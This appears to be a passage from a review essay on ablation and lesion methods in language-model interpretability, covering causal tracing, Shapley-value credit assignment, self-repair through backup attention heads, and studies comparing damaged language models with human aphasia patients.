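*Optimal ablation for interpretability* tries to separate these two kinds of harm. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. This constant carries no information about the current sentence, but it disrupts later layers as little as a constant can. In a test on GPT-2, replacing a typical component this way did only a small fraction of the damage that zeroing it did. Most of the damage from zeroing such components therefore came from the zero itself rather than from the lost information.

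The choice of method can also change which components look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) compared ways of disrupting a model's input before restoring parts of its activity. Adding random noise to a word could make different parts of the network look important than replacing it with another word did.

The English-only neurons in the distribution-aware study are an extreme case. Replacing their activations with averages from other languages badly damaged the model's English, but zeroing them did almost no harm, so the model can do without the information they carry. The averages probably pushed the model away from English, whereas zeros mostly left it alone. The two results, taken separately, would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model needs these neurons for English. When researchers report only one kind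 of ablation, readers cannot tell whether the model needs the neurons or the replacement values caused the damage.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If a method locates knowledge in a network, it should help engineers change that knowledge. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model the start of a factual sentence, such as one about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and added noise to the tower's name so that the model no longer predicted "Paris". They then restored the original activity in one part of the network at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. When the researchers rewrote the weights in one of those layers to encode a different answer, the model gave that answer.

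Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing helped with editing. For many facts, they edited different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. When the researchers changed the goal of the editing, they found a weak relation in one version, but the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

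This result undermines the use of a successful edit as proof that a fact was stored in the edited layers, because an edit can override a fact at an earlier or later stage without changing the place that holds it. It does not show that causal tracing had found the wrong layers.

Later work suggests that location can matter if researchers identify what a component does, not just how much it affects the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited parts of models that earlier analysis had linked to looking facts up. These edits held up better against rephrased questions and attempts to retrain the old fact than edits to parts chosen for their effect on the output. However, Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that the best possible edits to randomly chosen attention heads could be as effective as retraining the whole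 model.

The same caution applies to neurons that researchers use to switch a model into Japanese. The switch shows that these neurons can influence the choice of language. To show that they are special, researchers would also have to test other neurons chosen at random and find that even the best settings for those don't make the model write Japanese.

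## Redundant parts, compensation and relearning

Removing components one at a time can miss spare copies, as in the earlier example of two groups of neurons, A and B, that each hold the French verb endings. The table compares this case with one in which the model needs both groups. In each case, the model scores 1 if it gets the endings right and 0 otherwise.

| Groups in place | Score if either group is enough | Score if the model needs both |
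|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either group is enough on its own, removing one at a time doesn't lower the score, so the losses add up to 0. If the model needs both groups, removing either one lowers the score by the whole point, so the losses add up to 2. In both cases, the two groups together contribute only one point.

Game theorists divide credit of this kind with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine removing every component and then putting them back in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in the score when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

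γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

n is the number of components, R is one of the n! orders, S_R is the set of components already back when component i returns, and v is the score. When either group is enough on its own, the first to return raises the score by one point. A comes first in half the orders and B in the other half, so each has a value of ½.

When the model needs both groups, the second one restored gets the point, so each again has a value of ½. The Shapley value alone therefore doesn't distinguish spare copies from partners. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) add a measure that does. They take the value of the pair and subtract the value each component has when the other is missing. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for spare copies and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for partners. They call a negative result redundancy and a positive one synergy.

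Neither measure identifies which groups hold the verb endings. Suppose the model needs at least one of A and B, which both hold the endings, and also a third group, C, which holds none but switches the model into French. When the groups are restored one at a time, C's return completes a working set in four of the six possible orders. C therefore gets two thirds of the credit, and A and B get one sixth each.

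### A network with 19 neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested single and combined lesions on a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network, which had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons received a compressed description of two successive frames, and six each represented an action. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, so it could not relearn.

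When the researchers disabled neurons one at a time, most of the losses had little effect. This was true of neuron 0, even though disabling it cut all 11 of its connections, including one to itself. The researchers then cut connections one at a time, and cutting neuron 0's connection to itself was the most harmful. It did more damage than disabling the whole neuron.

They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and nearly all of its value came from its connection to itself. An input neuron that had looked unimportant got a large negative value, which the researchers traced to its connection to neuron 0.

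The explanation is that neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. The input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself holds it down. Without that restraint, neuron 0 wins too often against the other actions, and the player stands still under fire. Cutting the input as well removes the excitation, and play recovers. In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for standing still:

| Self-connection | Input connection | Play |
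|---|---|---|
| In place | In place | 1 |
| Cut | In place | 0 |
| In place | Cut | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

In this table the self-connection has a Shapley value of +½ and the input connection −½. Their interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1, and this pair also had the strongest synergy in the real network. "Synergy" is misleading here, because the two connections contribute nothing together; the self-connection only cancels the harm that the input connection would do alone.

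In the Sprague effect, a second lesion restores function lost to a first. The effect is named after James Sprague, who published the original experiments in 1966. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the original case. Damage to the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and a later lesion to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side can partly restore it. One theory is that the first lesion leaves a competing region free to inhibit the damaged side, and the second lesion removes that region. Frontal damage that reverses neglect, as in the patients Xu and colleagues mention, fits the same description.

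The game-playing network also shows that a second measurement may not reveal the mistake. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. The lesions that changed these correlations most also lowered the score most, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. A researcher who had only the single lesions would therefore have had two reasons to ignore neuron 0. This is only one network, so we can't tell from it how often single lesions mislead.

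But the Shapley ranking is not simply the true one, because when components are restored in random order, each returns on average to a network that still lacks half of its other parts. A high value therefore depends a good deal on how the component behaves in badly damaged networks. The intact network does play about as well without neuron 0. Relying on damaged networks is a greater concern for language models, because a model missing half its components may produce only gibberish.

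### One symptom with several causes

Stroke researchers can't choose which combinations of regions to remove, and they can also miss a region that matters when they compare patients. In *How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses* (2018), Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues studied 359 English speakers with damage to the left hemisphere. They looked for places where damage was associated with trouble finding words, measured by spoken and written picture naming. They controlled for lesion size and for problems with understanding, articulation and copying.

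The first analysis found one region in the temporal lobe and one in the frontal lobe. The researchers then excluded the 232 patients who had damage to more than a quarter of either region and repeated the analysis on the remaining 127. This second analysis found a third region in the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain.

Sparing the putamen appeared to protect naming in the smaller sample, but this effect was hidden in the full sample of 359 patients because 37 of them had word-finding trouble with the putamen largely intact. Most of the 37 had frontal or temporal damage instead. Adding more patients of the same kind would not have made the effect clearer.

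The putamen finding is fragile. Only 13 of the 127 patients had damage there, only three of them had the naming problem, and the result disappeared when the researchers excluded those three. Their lesions were also much larger than the putamen, so the study can't show that damage to the putamen alone is enough to cause the problem.

The study's figures also allow a rough check for spare capacity. Of the patients with severe damage to the frontal region alone, 26% had the naming problem, against 43% for the temporal region alone and 68% for both. If each kind of damage independently caused the problem at its own rate, the expected figure for both would be

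1 − (1 − 0.26) × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.58

If each region could fully stand in for the other, damage to one alone would have little effect, and damage to both would have a large one. The observed 68% is a little above 58%, but the gap could easily be due to chance in groups this small. It could also reflect larger strokes, which patients with damage to both regions probably had. The patients were tested an average of five years after their strokes, so some may have lost words at first and regained them. In that case the damaged region had mattered, even though the test no longer showed it.

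Ablation avoids the error that led researchers to overlook the putamen, because they compare a damaged model with the same model intact. This comparison reveals a component the model needs, regardless of which other components it also needs. It misses components whose loss the rest of the network can compensate for.

### Compensation within a single pass

A language model can partly compensate for an ablation without retraining, which researchers call self-repair. The weights don't change, but later layers receive a different residual stream and so compute something different within the same forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate.

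Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They used logits, the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has supplied the other 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from rescaling of the residual stream, which amplifies whatever remains when a component is removed. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

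Most of the later work uses a small task in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the right name, and earlier researchers had found eight others that seem to act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well lowers the lead by 1.9 times as much as the heads' separate effects would predict.

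Gong and colleagues also prove that no score calculated for each component in the intact model can reliably tell a perfectly dormant backup from a useless component. Their own method removes the main heads first. It then compares how much each other head matters before and after:

score of head u = effect of removing u when the main heads are gone − effect of removing u when they are present

This score ranks a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time. The best score based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar overall damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the search depends on removing the right heads, not just on weakening the model.

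"Dormant backup" suggests a part that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is no waiting and no switching on. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers weakened their signal by steps, and measured how much various later units contributed at each step. A part that waited for a failure would contribute the same amount until the signal had fallen far enough, and then start to rise. Most units instead followed a straight line:

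contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The units with negative slopes always counteract the signal, so they counteract it less when it weakens. The researchers call them counterweights.

The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Suppose the main head adds 1.0 to the correct name's lead and a second head adds 0.5 − 0.5λ.

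| Heads in place | Main head | Second head | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Main head only | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Second head only | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | – | – | 0.0 |

Removing the second head alone changes nothing, so it looks dormant. Removing both heads causes a loss of 1.0, twice the sum of the separate losses. The second head follows one fixed rule throughout, so a combined loss larger than that sum doesn't prove that anything switched on. Ahmad and colleagues also tested heads in GPT-2 small on the task with names. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

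On either account, a harmless ablation doesn't show that a component holds no useful information. The second head in the table holds 0.5 of evidence for the right name, but removing it from the intact model doesn't hurt performance. A counterweight with no evidence of its own can also make an ablation look less harmful than it should. If the main head adds 1.0 and a counterweight always subtracts 40% of that, removing the main head lowers the total by only 0.6, even though no other part of the model has evidence for the right name.

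Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, more strongly when that layer wrote more. This develops during training and affects nearly all tokens. Weakening a layer in such a model should automatically weaken the correction that follows. This pattern can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it but still repairs itself.

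### How much a model repairs

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into three parts: weaker suppression by heads known to suppress the answer, the net change in all other components, and the effect of rescaling. The loss in the output is the removed heads' contribution minus these three parts. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The 0.51 is a net total, so it could include spare copies, more counterweights or both.

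The amount of repair also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits from six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than it lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. The smallest had about 1.1 logits of suppression to relax, compared with 0.2 in the largest. A second family of models showed the same trend.

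If this holds for other abilities, a harmless ablation is weaker evidence in a small model than in a large one. So far the evidence for the trend comes from one task and from models that are all small by present standards.

Some abilities may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models relied on to represent whether something is alive, then searched the remaining connections for a backup. It found almost nothing that could serve the same function. According to the paper, the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

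The experiments on names and on true statements used only English, so it is unclear how much self-repair affects language-specific neurons. But self-repair could explain some of the null results for these neurons. The 27 Chinese-only neurons in the distribution-aware study may be unimportant, or the 232 that Chinese shares only with Japanese may compensate when the 27 are disabled. A researcher could test this by disabling some of the 232 first, then checking whether disabling the 27 has a larger effect than before.

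### Recovery over months

Patients recover over weeks and years as swelling goes down, intact regions start to work again, and they practise. Therapy in one language mostly helps that language. According to *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models*, some patients also improve somewhat in the untreated language, but the evidence comes from single cases and small, mixed groups.

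An improvement in the untreated language is evidence about what the stroke destroyed. If a patient practises Spanish names for pictures and then names more of them in English, the therapy did not teach the English words. They probably survived the stroke, and practice made them easier to retrieve, perhaps through the meanings that both languages share. However, a patient who lives in the United States hears English every day and may have relearned some of the words outside the clinic.

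A team led by Swathi Kiran at Boston University built a model called BiLex to work out which of a patient's languages to treat. *An Introduction to Machine Learning for Speech-Language Pathologists* describes the model as having one map of meanings, which both languages share, and a separate map of sounds for each language. The connections between meanings and sounds grow stronger when both are active together. The researchers adjust the model to match a patient's history with each language and the impairment after the stroke, then simulate therapy in each language.

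The team tested its recommendations in a double-blind randomized trial, published in 2026, with 48 Spanish-English speakers who had long-term aphasia. *Telerehabilitation for Word Retrieval Deficits in Bilinguals With Aphasia* describes the design. For each patient, BiLex predicted which therapy language would bring the greatest benefit across both languages. The team randomly assigned each patient to therapy in that language or the other one. The therapy was based on word meanings and was otherwise the same for both groups.

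Galvin reports in *BU Researchers Use “Digital Twins” to Predict Language Recovery After Stroke* that all the patients improved, but the two groups did not clearly differ. In Boston University's *How AI is unlocking new paths to recovery for bilingual aphasia patients*, Kiran says the simulations did capture differences between patients once the researchers grouped them by language history or severity.

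The trial's main comparison did not show that following BiLex's advice helped. It could have missed a moderate benefit, because a trial with 24 patients in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) but only about a 40% chance of detecting a moderate one (0.5). The findings for smaller groups of patients need testing in another trial, since dividing 48 people in several ways is likely to produce a pattern somewhere by chance. Because every patient had therapy, the trial can't show how much of the improvement the therapy caused.

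The result also doesn't show whether the two languages share a system of meanings. That assumption is built into BiLex, and it could be correct even if the model is poor at choosing a therapy. *Modeling bilingual naming performance through laterally-connected SOMs* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that also accounts for response times and common naming errors, but leaves impairment and treatment for later work.

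### Retraining the undamaged parts

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, tried a kind of rehabilitation on a language model. They used OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each and sends every token to eight experts per layer. To damage an expert, they replaced its weights with random numbers, reasoning that injured brain tissue often stays active. They damaged the experts one at a time and ranked them by how much this harmed grammar and, separately, meaning. Then they damaged the top 10% for grammar in one copy of the model and the top 20% for meaning in another.

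The researchers froze the damaged experts and retrained only the others, first on everyday English dialogues and then on examples of the same kind as those in the test. They kept separate examples for testing.

| Test | Intact | Damaged | After dialogues | After practice on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (% correct) | 75.4 | 57.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| Meaning (correlation with human ratings) | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

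The dialogues restored about 44% of the loss in grammar and 25% of the loss in meaning. The undamaged experts can therefore take over some of the damaged experts' function, so the initial loss may be larger than the permanent one. It is less clear what they took over, because an expert with random weights loses its knowledge and also adds noise to the residual stream. Some of the recovery may come from other experts learning to cancel that noise.

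The scores after practice on the task are weak evidence of recovery. A damaged model that reaches 98.9%, when the intact one scored 75.4%, has learned to do well on that test rather than regained an old ability. Wang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the original, not with an intact copy given the same training. If an intact copy had also reached 98.9%, the damage would have had no lasting effect on the test score. If training on dialogues alone had raised the intact copy's score by eight points, the same gain in the damaged model would not count as repair.

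### What fast relearning would show

Suppose that an ablation ruins a model's French, and that training on 10,000 French sentences restores it. The model still has its English and Spanish, its knowledge of the world and a general grasp of how sentences work, all of which make French easier to learn. So the recovery doesn't show that most of its French had survived, even though the model originally learned French from vastly more text.

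A proper comparison would use a second model with the same design, trained the same way but without any French. If that model needs ten million sentences to reach the same level, the ablated model must have kept something from its earlier French training, though not necessarily vocabulary or grammar. If the ablation damaged only the model's tendency to select French, a few thousand sentences might restore it.

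The clearest evidence would come from words that the retraining text leaves out. A researcher could retrain the ablated model on French recipes and then ask it for the French word for the animal called a bat, "chauve-souris" (literally "bald mouse"), which nobody could guess from English or find in a recipe. If the model could not produce the word before retraining but can afterwards, the word must have survived the ablation, because the retraining did not teach it. If the ablated neurons also stayed at zero throughout, the word must have survived outside them, though they may have held a copy too.

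Slow relearning would be much harder to interpret. The French may be gone, or the ablation may have cut off the only route to it, and building a new route may take as long as learning the words again. Retraining also changes weights throughout the network, so it can overwrite the knowledge the researcher is looking for. It is safer to test first for surviving French without changing any weights, such as by giving the model the first words of an answer.

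The same reasoning applies to patients. A patient who regains words that came up in therapy may have relearned them. If they also regain words that nobody has used around them since the stroke, the patient had probably kept those words.

### The cost of removing parts together

A network with N components has 2ᴺ possible combinations of lesions. The game-playing network has 524,288 combinations for its 19 neurons and more than two quadrillion for its 51 connections. In the smallest LLaMA-2, testing each feed-forward neuron alone takes about 352,000 ablations, and testing every pair takes about 62 billion. The number of possible combinations of these neurons has more than 100,000 digits.

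Random sampling is the usual way to reduce the work. Fakhar and Hilgetag drew 1,000 orders, which required about 70,000 different lesions. The expected error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the 2016 study, Zavaglia and colleagues consider sampling suitable for up to about 100 components. They also describe a second shortcut for when researchers can't make the lesions. They trained a program on data from 148 stroke patients to predict the severity of symptoms for all 256 combinations of damage to eight regions on each side of the brain. The accuracy of these predictions limits the accuracy of the Shapley values.

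Researchers could group a language model's neurons and treat each group as one component. With 50 groups, 1,000 orders take at most about 50,000 tests, which is fewer than testing every neuron alone. The result doesn't show which neurons within a group matter, but researchers can divide the most important groups and repeat the analysis.

The method of Gong and colleagues needs only two tests per candidate, because it looks for substitutes for one chosen set of components. A version that estimates the effects from gradients needs even less compute and found the known backups almost as well. Such a search could start from the neurons already linked to French and look for others that become important once those are removed. But if three groups of neurons each hold the French verb endings, the search would miss the two backups. With the first group removed, each of the other two can compensate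 for the loss of the other, so neither seems important when tested alone.

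## How closely damaged language models resemble patients

Findings from patients would apply to language models most easily if damage affected both in similar ways. Since 2025, several teams have tested this by damaging models, giving them written versions of clinical language tests, and comparing their errors with those of patients. Each team worked in a single language, so none compared a patient's unequal loss of two languages with a model's. But their results show how much similarity researchers can assume.

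### Clinical tests for damaged models

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights to zero in one of a layer's seven main weight matrices, four of which belong to attention and three to the feed-forward network. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test of describing, understanding and repeating. Another language model checked each answer for 21 symptoms. The researchers compared 112,426 of these answers with 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

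Feed-forward damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, and attention damage in 56.8%. Answers were slightly more often vague, formulaic or off topic after feed-forward damage. This difference recurred across model families and remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. The symptom that differed most, unclear meaning, was only 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage. Roll and colleagues also describe attention damage as worse for sounds and fluency, although one of their fluency symptoms, false starts, was more common after feed-forward damage.

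Damage to early layers mainly caused problems with meaning and grammar, while problems with sounds and fluency peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Lesions in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. But a test in English could easily miss what those layers do for other languages, since most of the outbound neurons Tezuka and Inoue identified were in the final layer.

The damaged models had very different symptoms from the human speakers.

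| Symptom | Human speech samples | Answers from damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Getting stuck in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off the topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. Clinicians recognize a type of aphasia by symptoms that occur together. In a smaller set of texts that experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. By a fixed rule, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia reflect how the human brain is organized, rather than what any damaged language system would produce.

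Part of the contrast comes from the way the researchers tested the models. The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely. In one model, the loops caused by one kind of feed-forward damage disappeared when the model chose tokens with some randomness and a penalty for repetition. A model that always produces another token also can't fall silent, as a patient can while searching for a word. The different combinations of symptoms are harder to attribute to the testing method, but they come from small models. In a model with seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once.

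### Lesions aimed at a type of aphasia

Other researchers have tried to reproduce particular types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and leave out grammatical words but understand fairly well. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense, and understanding is poor.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, looked for components linked to each type of aphasia. They used OLMoE, the model with experts used in the retraining experiment, and OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained one copy of each model on speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on speech from people with Wernicke's. They ranked components by their contribution to this training, then replaced the weights of the top 0.5% to 2% in the original model with random numbers.

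The intact models scored about 94 out of 100 on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, just above the clinical cut-off for aphasia of 93.8. Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size, and larger lesions lowered it further. The Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing about equal harm in OLMo, but the Wernicke lesion did more harm in OLMoE, where the two lesions also differed more in which grammatical tasks they affected. The researchers infer that mixture-of-experts models separate the two types of aphasia better.

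The score measures an aphasia's severity but not its type, so these results can't show that the two lesions caused different kinds of aphasia. The researchers mainly offer examples as evidence of a difference. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered only "Yes" after the Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after the Wernicke lesion. A separate program did distinguish Broca-like from Wernicke-like text, but the researchers used it on the copies trained on patients' speech, not on the damaged models. The selection method is also puzzling, because the components that help a model imitate Broca's aphasia are not necessarily the ones whose loss would cause it.

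*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers come from damage to separate components. In 13 comparisons, the lesions that produced them shared 517 attention heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Lesions found with one task also rarely produced the same type of aphasia on another. This is a serious mismatch with patients, because a person's Broca's aphasia isn't limited to one task, such as describing pictures.

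Roll and colleagues also found that some lesions resembled some types of human aphasia more than others, but only "when we deliberately look for it". So the two teams disagree more about how much a partial resemblance means than about the data.

### Matching individual patients

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to match individual patients instead of types. They used LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, and a standard test in which 278 patients had named 175 pictures. The test sorts responses into seven categories:

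- correct
- semantic errors, such as "moth" for "butterfly"
- formal errors, which are real words that sound similar, such as "buttercup"
- mixed errors, which are similar in both sound and meaning, such as "dragonfly"
- unrelated words, such as "table"
- invented words, such as "flitterfly"
- no response

The researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights. Each setting specified one of 40 layers, the share of that layer's units to damage, and the strength of the noise. They tried 4,000 settings, each with 50 random selections of units, for a total of 200,000 damaged versions. A version matched a patient on a category if their counts differed by no more than a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary between two sessions. For the main results, a version had to match a patient on at least six of the seven categories.

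| How the researchers chose the damage | Patients matched |
|---|---|
| Best setting, with the best choice of units | 97.8% |
| Same setting, with the median result over 50 choices of units | 55.8% |
| Best of five settings picked at random | 34.9% |
| One setting picked at random | 13.4% |

The first row is the headline result, but it depends heavily on the search. Suppose that each setting had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given patient, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 4,000 settings would match is

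1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

This shows that a search this large could match nearly every patient even if each attempt were very unlikely to succeed. It doesn't estimate how many of the matches were accidental, because the real settings are not independent and neighbouring ones do similar damage. The problem also affects the 55.8%, because the researchers had already chosen the setting by its best result.

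In one comparison, Yang and colleagues gave real damaged models and artificial error profiles the same number of chances to match a patient, testing five at a time. They generated the artificial profiles from the statistics of the damaged models' errors. The damaged models matched 34.9% of patients, and the artificial profiles matched 25.8%. The damaged models therefore produce patient-like combinations of errors somewhat more often than expected from their general error rates. This advantage disappeared under a looser standard of five categories.

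In a stronger test, researchers would choose the damage to the model using half of the pictures, then predict the patient's errors on the other half. Better still, they could choose the damage using picture naming and predict how well the patient repeats or understands sentences.

The model hardly ever made formal errors. Averaged over layers, they peaked at about 3.5% of its responses, compared with about 38% in the patients whose main errors were formal. The search failed to match six patients, four of whom belonged to this group. Others in the group may have counted as matched on the six remaining categories. The researchers explain that the model doesn't look words up by their sound. Damage can make it produce a string that sounds like the target, but that string is rarely another real word.

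Finding one match among 200,000 damaged models proves little, but if a common human error doesn't appear in any quantity across that many, this is good evidence that the model handles words differently than people do.

### From a model's errors to a human lesion

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to relate a damaged model's errors to places in the brain, using a method they call the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM). They first used data from patients (214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion) to find equations that predict damage in 24 brain regions from a person's mix of errors. Then they damaged LLaVA 1.6 and entered its mix of errors into the equations to get a predicted human lesion.

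To check the prediction, they found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's and averaged those patients' real lesions. This average resembled the predicted lesion more closely than random patients' lesions did in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. However, its correlation with the predicted lesion was higher by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

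These results are more informative about the patients than about the model. The equations already encoded which lesions go with which errors in these same patients, so given any mix of errors, even an invented one, they should tend to predict a lesion like those of patients who make similar errors. The model contributes only its mix of errors, and the equations do not include which layer the researchers damaged. Running the same analysis on invented mixes would show whether the damaged model adds anything. The very small p-values are also misleading, because they are calculated as if thousands of related lesions in one model were independent experiments.

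Fridriksson and colleagues also report that the model's semantic errors pointed to one set of language regions and its sound errors to another, as in patients. They acknowledge that this pattern may come from the patients' data. Two of them own shares in companies with patents on the method.

The two studies of LLaVA disagree about the effects of damaging particular layers. Yang and colleagues found early layers the most vulnerable, with an average accuracy of 20% after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. Fridriksson and colleagues found early layers unusually robust. Semantic errors mainly followed damage to layers 17 to 29 in the first study but peaked with damage to about layers 8 to 20 in the second. The results differ even though the teams overlap and damaged the same model with the same kind of noise, so a map of functions based on either study alone would be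 unreliable.

### The same symptom from different causes

Even if a damaged model made exactly the same errors as patients, the causes might differ. A patient may know what a picture shows and try to name it, but be unable to find the word. The test counts this as "no response". Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that a heavily damaged model may get the same result because its whole process of generating text has collapsed.

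*Finding Modularity in Large Language Models* (Wang and Li, 2025) provides a more extreme example. Wang and Li damaged a Chinese model that describes pictures and compared its output with speech from 51 Mandarin-speaking patients. Global aphasia, in which nearly every language ability fails, usually follows a large stroke, but it was the easiest type to imitate in the model, requiring damage to 1% of the weights in only three of 224 parts. The damaged model produced random symbols such as "t-000}", probably because it had lost the ability to write Chinese characters. This output resembles the speech of patients with global aphasia only in that both communicate little.

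Researchers can compare internal activity as well as output. Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, measured how often activity moves from one state to another and how long it stays in each. In brain recordings, these measures distinguished people with mainly receptive aphasia, people with mainly expressive aphasia, and healthy people. This comparison is more demanding than counting errors, but two systems could move between states at similar rates and still compute different things.

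The cause of an impairment is easier to identify when a proposed mechanism predicts a result that researchers did not use to choose the lesion. For example, if a model and a patient seem to have the same trouble retrieving words, a hint such as the first sound or letter should help both. If only the patient improves, their similar scores had different causes.

### Damaged models as test beds

Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose using damaged models as stand-ins for patients to test ideas about rehabilitation. Wang, Sun and colleagues had already retrained a model's undamaged experts with that aim. Fridriksson and colleagues imagine a "digital twin" of each patient and simulations of thousands of virtual patients. Such simulations would be valuable because a real patient can't try several therapies from the same starting point.

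However, a digital twin chosen to match a patient's current errors may not respond to therapy as the patient does. Yang and colleagues say that their data don't test this, but they cite the BiLex trial as an example of using a digital twin to choose treatment. The trial's main comparison found no clear benefit.

Fridriksson and colleagues also propose using patients to evaluate research on models. They point out that some models can lose 40% of their layers without doing worse on a popular benchmark, so such benchmarks are a poor guide to what an ablation has damaged. Clinical tests separate naming, repetition and understanding more carefully. Researchers can test these abilities separately in models without assuming that a model's layers correspond to brain regions.

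Damaged models can also test the reasoning doctors use to locate brain damage, whether or not the models resemble patients. A researcher could damage a model in a known place and ask a colleague to locate the damage by the same reasoning, using only the model's test results. If the colleague regularly picks the wrong place, even with complete results and thousands of examples, doctors would have reason to ask what extra facts about the brain make the method work for patients.

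Little of this work concerns people with two languages. Of the 42 publications that Chen, Cao and Cheng reviewed, only 12 were computer simulations, and only seven of those simulated damage. Only one lesion study, Sajid and colleagues' simulation of A.D., covered both language switching and translation. Nearly half of the 12 simulations concerned English and Spanish, which use the same alphabet and have grammars that are similar in many ways. The only study to use a large language model used it to recognize aphasic speech.

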